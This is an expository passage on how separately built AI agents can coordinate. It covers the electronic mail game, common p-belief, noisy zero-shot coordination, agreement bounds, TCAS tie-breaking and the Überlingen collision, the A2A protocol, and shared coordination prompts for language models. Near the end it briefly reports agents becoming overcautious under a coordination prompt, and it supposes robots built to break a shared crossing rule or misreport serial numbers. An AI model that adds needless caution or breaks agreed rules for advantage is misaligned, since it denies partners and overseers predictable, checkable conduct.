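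The rule helps even if only one builder adopts it. If one robot stops when its reading is close and the other never does, they pull towards opposite sides about 0.4% of the time.

Stopping, however, creates two new boundaries, one between stopping and going left and one between stopping and going right. In 8.8% of cases, one of two cautious robots stops while the other keeps going. This does no harm when they are carrying a table together, since either can hold it still. On a road, stopping could be worse than having no rule if the car behind doesn't expect the one in front to brake, so the fallback has to be safe whatever the partner does.

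### The electronic mail game

Agents could also try to remove their doubts by sending messages. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows how this can fail.

Alice and Bob should normally both stay, but in an emergency both should leave. Emergencies happen 10% of the time, and only Alice can see them. Each player earns 1 if both do the right thing. A player who leaves alone loses 2, while the one who stays gets 0.

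In an emergency, Alice's computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. Each computer confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Alice and Bob each see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

If there is no emergency, Alice stays. The rest follows one step at a time:

- Bob's computer has sent nothing. Either there is no emergency (90%) or Alice's message got lost (0.1%), so he stays.
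- Alice's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost or Bob's confirmation did. The message had to survive before Bob could confirm it, so its loss is slightly more likely, at 50.3%. In that case Bob stays. Leaving is worth at most 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2, or about −0.51, so Alice stays too.
- Bob's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. The odds are the same. If his confirmation got lost, Alice has sent only one message and stays. Bob therefore stays as well.

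The argument never stops. Even if each computer has sent a hundred messages, both players stay and ignore an emergency that both know about.

In the graph of readings, Alice's count of 1 can occur with Bob's count of 0 or 1, Bob's count of 1 can occur with Alice's count of 1 or 2, and so on. A single chain of possibilities connects "no emergency" to every count, however high, so the emergency never becomes common knowledge.

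The players would do better with fewer messages. If Bob's computer sends no confirmations, Alice can leave in every emergency and Bob can leave whenever he gets her message. Alice's expected payoff in an emergency is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, and neither player gains by changing their plan. They succeed in 99% of emergencies, although they still have no common knowledge. With confirmations, this plan fails because a missing one gives Alice a reason to doubt that Bob got her message.

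### When high confidence is enough

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) made the difference between the two versions precise by replacing knowledge with belief of probability at least p. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When p is close to 1, players can do almost as well as they could with common knowledge.

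When Alice's single message arrives, the emergency is common 0.99-belief: Bob is certain of it, and Alice is 99% sure that he is. When confirmations are automatic, there is always some count at which a player thinks the partner is slightly more likely than not to be a step behind, so common belief in the emergency never exceeds about 0.497. Leaving is worthwhile only for a player who is at least two-thirds sure that the partner will leave too, a level of confidence that a single message can support but an unlimited exchange of confirmations cannot.

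The cameras have the same weakness as the confirmations. Wherever the boundary is, a robot whose reading falls exactly on it has about even odds that its partner's reading is on the other side. This did not harm the robots with the table, because stopping was safe for both. If a robot were harmed by going while its partner stopped, a robot just outside the stopping zone would do better to stop too. The zone would then grow from both sides until neither robot moved.

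Rubinstein's result also depends on who bears the loss when only one player leaves. In his game, the player who leaves alone bears all of it. In most tasks used to study zero-shot coordination, the partners share one reward. Suppose both players lost 2 whenever only one of them left. If Alice has one unconfirmed message and assumes that Bob leaves if he got it, her expected payoff is −0.51 for leaving and about −0.99 for staying, so she would leave. The best plan is then for both players to treat every message count above zero as the same observation, and so ignore how many confirmations there have been.

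Which result applies depends on whether the agents can tolerate failure and who bears the losses. If agents must never mismatch, they can use only differences between the connected pieces, and often there are none. If they share a reward and can tolerate occasional failures, they can use a reliable signal and accept the losses when it fails. If each bears its own losses, the builders should work out how sure an agent must be of its partner before acting, and check that every agent meant to act will be at least that sure.

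### Training on different copies of the task

Zero-shot coordination normally assumes that the rules and rewards are common knowledge, which for trained agents means that every builder has an identical copy of the simulator. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Each agent sees its own distorted copy of the task and then has to act in the true one. The agents still share common knowledge of how likely each true task is and how the distorted copies are generated from it.

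Builders can still use existing training methods by treating an unknown task like any other hidden fact. They make the true task part of the state and include each agent's distorted copy of it in that agent's observations. Anwar and colleagues could therefore train their agents with other-play.

The simplest test is a noisy lever game. Three levers have payoffs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and each agent sees the payoffs with random errors. If both agents pull the same lever, they earn its true payoff. Otherwise, they lose 2. Two agents that saw the true payoffs would average about 6.7 by both pulling the best lever, while two that chose at random would average 0.33. In a longer version, the agents play 16 rounds and see each other's previous move.

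Anwar and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

- Agents trained by self-play showed the usual gap between self-play and cross-play.
- Agents trained with one fixed amount of error did well with partners that had the same amount. When one agent saw the payoffs more accurately than the other, they did only as well as two agents with the poorer view.
- Agents trained with many amounts of error, with standard deviations from 0 to 5, made use of the better view. In the 16-round game, an agent that saw the exact payoffs and one whose errors had a standard deviation of 5 did about as well as two agents that both saw the exact payoffs.

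The last result makes sense because an agent with a poor view can watch which lever its partner pulls and copy it. In the one-round game, the agent has no earlier pull to watch, and varied training hardly helped. Varied training had a side benefit in a game where agents search a grid for valuable mines. Slow agents that had trained with faster partners explored more and earned more, even when they later played with other slow agents.

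A builder can't get these gains alone, which is a serious limitation for firms that don't coordinate their training. When Anwar and colleagues paired an agent trained on many amounts of error with one trained on a single amount, the pair did little better than two agents with the narrower training. One likely reason is that copying the partner's lever works only if exactly one agent does it.

The method also replaces the need for common knowledge of the task with a need for common knowledge of the errors in each agent's view of it. The results suggest that this knowledge need not be exact. Agents still coordinated well in the 16-round game when they had only a rough idea of how accurate their partner's view was, or when they trained as if all payoffs were equally likely. But coordination got worse with more agents, and Anwar and colleagues describe their work as quite preliminary. Coordination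 would be harder for two firms whose simulators differ in ways neither has thought of than for any of these agents.

### How much agents must say to agree

Agents that can talk before they act may be able to settle their differences. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates are equal.

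In his example, two people start with no idea how biased a coin is. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The exchange is harder if neither knows how often the other tossed the coin. Someone who got three heads and a tail would also say 2/3, but from more evidence. The two may then have to exchange revised estimates several times before they agree. Similarly, a robot that reports an 80% chance that a corridor is clear tells its partner little unless the partner knows whether the figure comes from one camera frame or a thousand.

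Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication such agreement can take. A group of N agents has to agree on M quantities, with estimates no more than ε apart, and they need not start with the same priors. In the worst case, any method requires a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of agents therefore quadruples this minimum, and doubling the number of quantities doubles it. Greater precision raises it more slowly, since each halving of ε adds the same amount.

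Nayebi also gives a method that always works if the agents reason perfectly. The number of messages it needs grows no faster than

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷/(ε²δ²)

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and D is the largest number of possible states for any of the quantities. The method works equally well if agents report only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact estimates. But D can be enormous, as 20 yes-or-no features already allow about a million states. For agents with limited computing power that estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, the time needed can grow exponentially with D, because they may have to draw a huge number of samples before a rare state turns up.

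These formulas leave out constant factors, so a builder can't use them to calculate how long two particular robots would have to talk. The minimum is not a great obstacle for two agents that have to agree on one quantity, but it becomes one for large groups that have to agree on many. This is a reason to settle on a few features that matter before the agents meet. Nayebi makes a similar recommendation about the values that people want AI systems to have.

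Close estimates don't guarantee matching actions. If two robots each stop when they think a crossing is more likely than not to be blocked, one that estimates a 51% chance will stop while one that estimates 49% will keep going. Nayebi points out that agents can instead exchange estimates of which action is best, but this doesn't settle which one to take when two actions are equally good. The analysis also assumes it is common knowledge which situations each agent can tell apart at every stage. To meet that condition, rival firms would have to share a lot about their sensors and software.

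## Publishing a shared rule and checking that it is followed

Rival firms can keep most of their sensors and software private if they publish a rule that all their systems follow. Aviation has done this for decades. An airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS II, has to coordinate within seconds with a unit on an aircraft it has never encountered, and a different manufacturer may have built that unit.

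### How TCAS II breaks ties

TCAS II instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Two aircraft that both climb could still collide, so they have to choose opposite directions. A booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), available on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, explains how they do it:

1. Each unit divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to estimate how long they have. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it acts when less than 35 seconds remain and the altitudes are close or converging.
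2. It checks whether the other aircraft has already sent a message with its choice. If so, it takes the opposite direction (with an exception for some manoeuvres that cross the other aircraft's altitude).
3. If there is no message, it predicts the separation from climbing and from descending. It generally picks the larger, but prefers not to cross the other aircraft's altitude.
4. It sends its choice once a second, as a restriction on the other aircraft. A unit that has chosen to climb restricts the other to downward manoeuvres.
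5. If both units chose at the same moment and picked the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses.

The transponder address is a number that identifies the aircraft. Both units have both numbers, so the addresses can give the two aircraft different roles. If aircraft 5 and aircraft 9 both choose to climb, aircraft 9 switches to descending. Without such a rule, both might switch and again choose the same direction. A designer who kept only the physically relevant inputs would discard the address, because it has no effect on how the aircraft fly.

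This procedure uses the address last. In most encounters the two units detect the threat at slightly different times, so the first message determines the outcome. This order also seems good for AI systems, which would use arbitrary differences only when the relevant ones leave a tie.

The address also has to stay the same. CAAB's *ANO10 Volume IV* (2024), an order from Bangladesh's civil aviation authority, lists it among the data that do not change in flight. The order also ties the address to the aircraft's installation, so that engineers can replace a transponder without resetting the address. It requires less than one undetected error in ten million transmissions between the antenna and the equipment. Messages can still get lost, so no exchange of messages can produce certainty, but each unit can choose a direction without an exchange.

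Under the shared rule, the units coordinate only on whether their aircraft go up or down. Each unit separately determines how steeply its aircraft should climb or descend.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. German air accident investigator BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) shows that the planes' collision-avoidance units (TCAS) gave opposite advice. The Boeing's unit advised its crew to descend, and they did. The Tupolev's unit advised a climb, but a controller in Zurich had told the crew to descend, and they kept descending. The planes collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's first advisory.

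TCAS is designed on the assumption that a crew's response depends only on the advisory. The Tupolev's crew let another input, the controller's instruction, override it. The controller couldn't correct this because he didn't know about the advisories. TCAS had no automatic link to the ground, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio only 13 seconds before the collision. BFU also attributes the collision to the controller's late instruction and the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night.

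The crews had learned different rules. The Tupolev's manual gave controllers' instructions the highest priority and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller came first. The Boeing's operator had based its training on an FAA circular with clear instructions. The BFU reviewed about a dozen sets of rules and guidance and found them incomplete and partly contradictory.

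One of them did contain the right rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, had included a note against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. BFU considered the note clear but badly placed, because it was in an annex that was mostly technical specifications. ICAO drew attention to it in a letter to member states, stressing the danger when both aircraft are coordinating. After the accident, ICAO also began consulting states on stronger wording in the procedures that crews use.

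If a crew did the opposite of its advisory, TCAS could reverse both advisories. But BFU found that the conditions for a reversal were not met. For example, the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less.

Testing had not removed this weakness. Chludzinski (1999) describes how Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, ran about two million simulated encounters between pairs of TCAS aircraft, based on real flight tracks, partly to test the new reversals. After the system entered service, people found that reversals could fail when two aircraft were close in altitude and moving the same way, and only one pilot was following the advisory. Version 7.1 added logic for this case. AI builders should therefore test their systems with partners that break the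 rule as well as partners that keep it.

Version 7.1 also replaced an instruction that pilots had misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite. The new instruction is "Level off, level off". Leveling off is sometimes a bigger change than the situation requires, but that is a small drawback for an instruction that is hard to misread.

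### What builders could publish

TCAS specifies the messages, the decision procedure and the tie-breaker. Builders of AI systems may be unable or unwilling to agree on that much. The table lists what they could publish instead, from most to least detailed. It assumes that an outsider can't see a system's code or training but can send it test inputs and watch what it does.

| Published | What partners then know | What can still differ | What an outsider can test |
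|---|---|---|---|
| Input format | Which raw inputs become identical | What each agent does with the inputs that remain different | Whether two versions of the same input lead to the same action |
| Simulator | The rules and rewards used in training | Private codes and other habits from training | How the agent plays in the simulator with unfamiliar partners |
| List of symmetries | Which relabellings should not matter | Habits that survive every relabelling | Whether actions change in step with the labels |
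| Tie-breaking rule | Which of several equally good choices to make | Whether each agent notices that there is a tie | Who gives way in a staged tie |
| Training method | How the partner got its habits | Seeds, network designs and settings | Only whether the agent behaves like others trained that way |
| Principles in words | What the partner is meant to aim for | How each agent applies them | How the agent behaves in chosen examples |

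More detail doesn't always make a rule easier to check. A rule that specifies a training method leaves builders fewer choices than one that states a principle, but an outsider can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone how it was trained. Builders who agree on a method could also publish a few reference agents trained with it. Anyone could then check whether a new agent works with them, without its builder having to reveal any code.

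Tie-breaking rules also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. An outsider can easily test a rule like the one in TCAS by staging a tie. A function that ranks whole policies, like the shared random network that Treutlein and colleagues tried, is harder to check because the outsider can't see which policies the builder had to choose from. They can still calculate the finished agent's rank if they can run it with a copy of itself. If an equally good known policy ranks higher, the builder either didn't find it or didn't follow the rule.

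Catching rare failures also takes many tests. If an agent breaks the rule in one situation out of 1,000, then 1,000 randomly chosen tests have a 37% chance of missing the fault. With 3,000 tests, the chance falls to 5%. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the situations the agent will meet and the builder can't train the agent on the test cases. A testing body should therefore publish the kinds of test it uses but keep the individual cases secret.

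### Input formats and agent protocols

A canonical data format turns different ways of writing the same data into one. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines such a format for JSON, a common way for programs to exchange data. It removes spaces between items, sorts named fields and writes numbers in one way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. It keeps the order of lists, so "lift, ramp" and "ramp, lift" remain different inputs, which matters for language models that favour the first option. It also preserves the difference between two encodings of an accented letter that look the same on screen. The sorting rule needs a precise definition because two common text encodings put some emoji and Hebrew letters in different orders. *RFC 8785* therefore includes test data with the expected result. Such conformance tests let builders find mistakes in their own programs without seeing anyone else's.

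Builders could also use the format to check that they have the same rule. Each builder could write its list of symmetries in canonical form and calculate a short fingerprint (a hash) from it. If two systems exchange fingerprints when they meet, each can tell whether the other claims to use the same list. A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the other system follows the list.

Protocols for AI agents standardise much of the communication between them. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol supported by more than 150 organisations, covers how agents find each other, communicate and carry out transactions, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. Version 1.0, its first stable specification, sets strict structures for messages (*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*) and draws on standards including RFC 8785 (*What's New in A2A Protocol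 v1.0*). A2A also has conformance tests, and Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* mentions further tests of whether toolkits for different programming languages work together.

These features help agents read each other's messages, but they don't determine which differences an agent's decisions should ignore. Suppose two agents receive the same valid message offering a lift and a ramp, and must both choose the same one. Both can pass every test of message format while one chooses the first option listed and the other chooses the cheapest. The Model Context Protocol standardises how AI applications connect to tools and data, which doesn't settle the choice either. A standard that settled it would have to specify decisions as well as messages, as TCAS does for whether an aircraft should climb or descend.

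Updates can also break communication between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a change in how programs identify what a message contains. Earlier versions used a field called "kind". Version 1.0 removes it, so programs have to check which other fields are present, and a program that still relies on "kind" can't interpret the new messages. Because teams upgrade at different times, the Java toolkit includes a layer that lets agents on version 1.0 work with agents on version 0.3.

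### Shared instructions for language models

Builders of language models could agree on principles written in ordinary words. Hayler and colleagues propose that separate developers give their agents the same short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under their hand-written version, the agent rejects any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify such conventions, it checks whether a different signalling code would work equally well and whether two players in the same position could swap roles.

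A program also searched for a better text. GPT-5.4 proposed versions, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for the cat-and-dog game and the bridge game. A critic then revised the programs to comply with each text, and the search favoured texts that helped separately written programs work together. The winning text is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It recommends actions that make sense under several ways the partner might plausibly interpret them, and advises against actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

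When each model played with a copy of itself, the hand-written text reduced the rate of serious failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. The table shows the failure rate in four of the nine games, where a failure is a score of zero or less.

| Game | Grok, without | Grok, with | GPT, without | GPT, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
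| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Symmetric Tiny Hanabi | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Matrix game | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |

Copies of one model are likely to interpret a text in the same way, so these results don't show that the text would help builders working separately. The cat-and-dog game is better evidence for that. Hayler and colleagues paired four models from different developers in all 16 combinations of roles, with five games for each. Every game played with the text earned the safe score of 5, compared with an average of about 3.3 without it. When the models instead got worked examples from three other games, the average was about 4.3, and two pairings scored −1. The samples are small, but stating the principle worked better than leaving the models to infer it.

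Agents that write programs benefited much less. In the cat-and-dog game, the average for programs by different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, but in most other games the text did not narrow the gap between self-play and cross-play. In symmetric Tiny Hanabi, nearly all the programs had shared a code that was arbitrary by the text's standard, and their average fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe score of 8.

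When Grok chose its moves directly, it did better with the shorter text than with the hand-written one. The shorter text also brought modest gains for programs written by different models. Neither text improved scores in the small version of Hanabi. The hand-written text also made agents overcautious in the ten-round games and at the bridge.

A partner who knows that an agent has this text still doesn't know what the agent will consider arbitrary. An outsider can't see the prompt, but can test the agent on new versions of the cat-and-dog game, with other animals and signals, and check whether it still removes the barrier. The tests should also include games in which a shared code is worth using, to catch agents that are too cautious.

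### Who chooses the rule

In aviation, ICAO sets international standards and national authorities put them into force. AI has no equivalent body for these decisions, so an industry group or a regulator would have to set the rules. Treutlein and colleagues' objection to arbitrary agreements is weaker for firms whose vehicles share a road, because the firms can agree years before two particular vehicles meet.

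Whoever chooses the rule should also decide what happens when it conflicts with another instruction. Two working TCAS units did not prevent the Überlingen collision, because the crews had no shared rule for resolving such a conflict. An AI system might face the same kind of conflict between a shared rule and its owner's instruction, and checking the equipment alone would not reveal it. In the US, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) covers how to use the equipment, and a separate circular covers how to approve it.

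### When only some builders adopt it

A rule spreads more easily if it is useful to the first builder who adopts it. TCAS is useful even when the other aircraft doesn't have it, provided that aircraft reports its altitude, because the unit can choose a direction from the flight paths. Removing the barrier in the cat-and-dog game is safe whether or not the partner has the shared text. Other rules need both sides to adopt them. A car gains nothing by obeying a traffic light if the other car decides by coin toss, and Anwar and colleagues' training with varied levels of error achieves little if only one side uses it.

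The designers of TCAS also planned for encounters between aircraft running different versions. Since version 7.0, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse its advisory if the flight paths change, and the other aircraft then reverses its own. The aircraft with the higher address can run any version, so airlines did not all have to upgrade at once.

Partial adoption can be hard to see from outside. The US required TCAS from 1993, and Europe and the Middle East from 2000, but Russia did not require it for domestic flights at the time of the accident. The Tupolev's operator had to install TCAS to fly to Europe, so it had the same equipment as the Boeing's operator, but its manual ranked the controller above TCAS.

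### When builders gain by breaking the rule

The crews at Überlingen both wanted to avoid a collision, but builders' interests may differ more. Suppose two firms' delivery robots meet at a crossing, where going first is worth 1 to a robot and going second is worth 0.6. If both wait, both get 0, and if they collide, each loses 10. Under the rule, the robot with the lower serial number goes first.

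A robot with the higher number gains by going anyway only if the other robot has less than about a 9% chance of going. As long as most robots follow the rule, no robot benefits from breaking it in a single encounter. But a firm can gain if its robots become known for never waiting. Other robots then do better to let them through, and the firm earns 1 at every crossing, instead of the average of 0.8 it would earn if each side went first half the time.

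The rule itself may also be unfair. Robots from a firm with low serial numbers would always go first, so firms would compete for low numbers or misreport them. To share the advantage, each robot could add both serial numbers to the date and let the robot with the lower number go first only if the total is odd. Both robots would have to use the same time zone. The serial numbers must be fixed in advance, as they are in aviation, or a robot could pick one that lets it go first.

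An outsider also needs to be able to find out who broke the rule. The BFU could work out what each crew did from both aircraft's flight recorders and the data stored in their TCAS units. If a robot recorded its inputs, the messages it received and the rule it applied, an outsider could investigate it in the same way, provided its owner couldn't alter the record.
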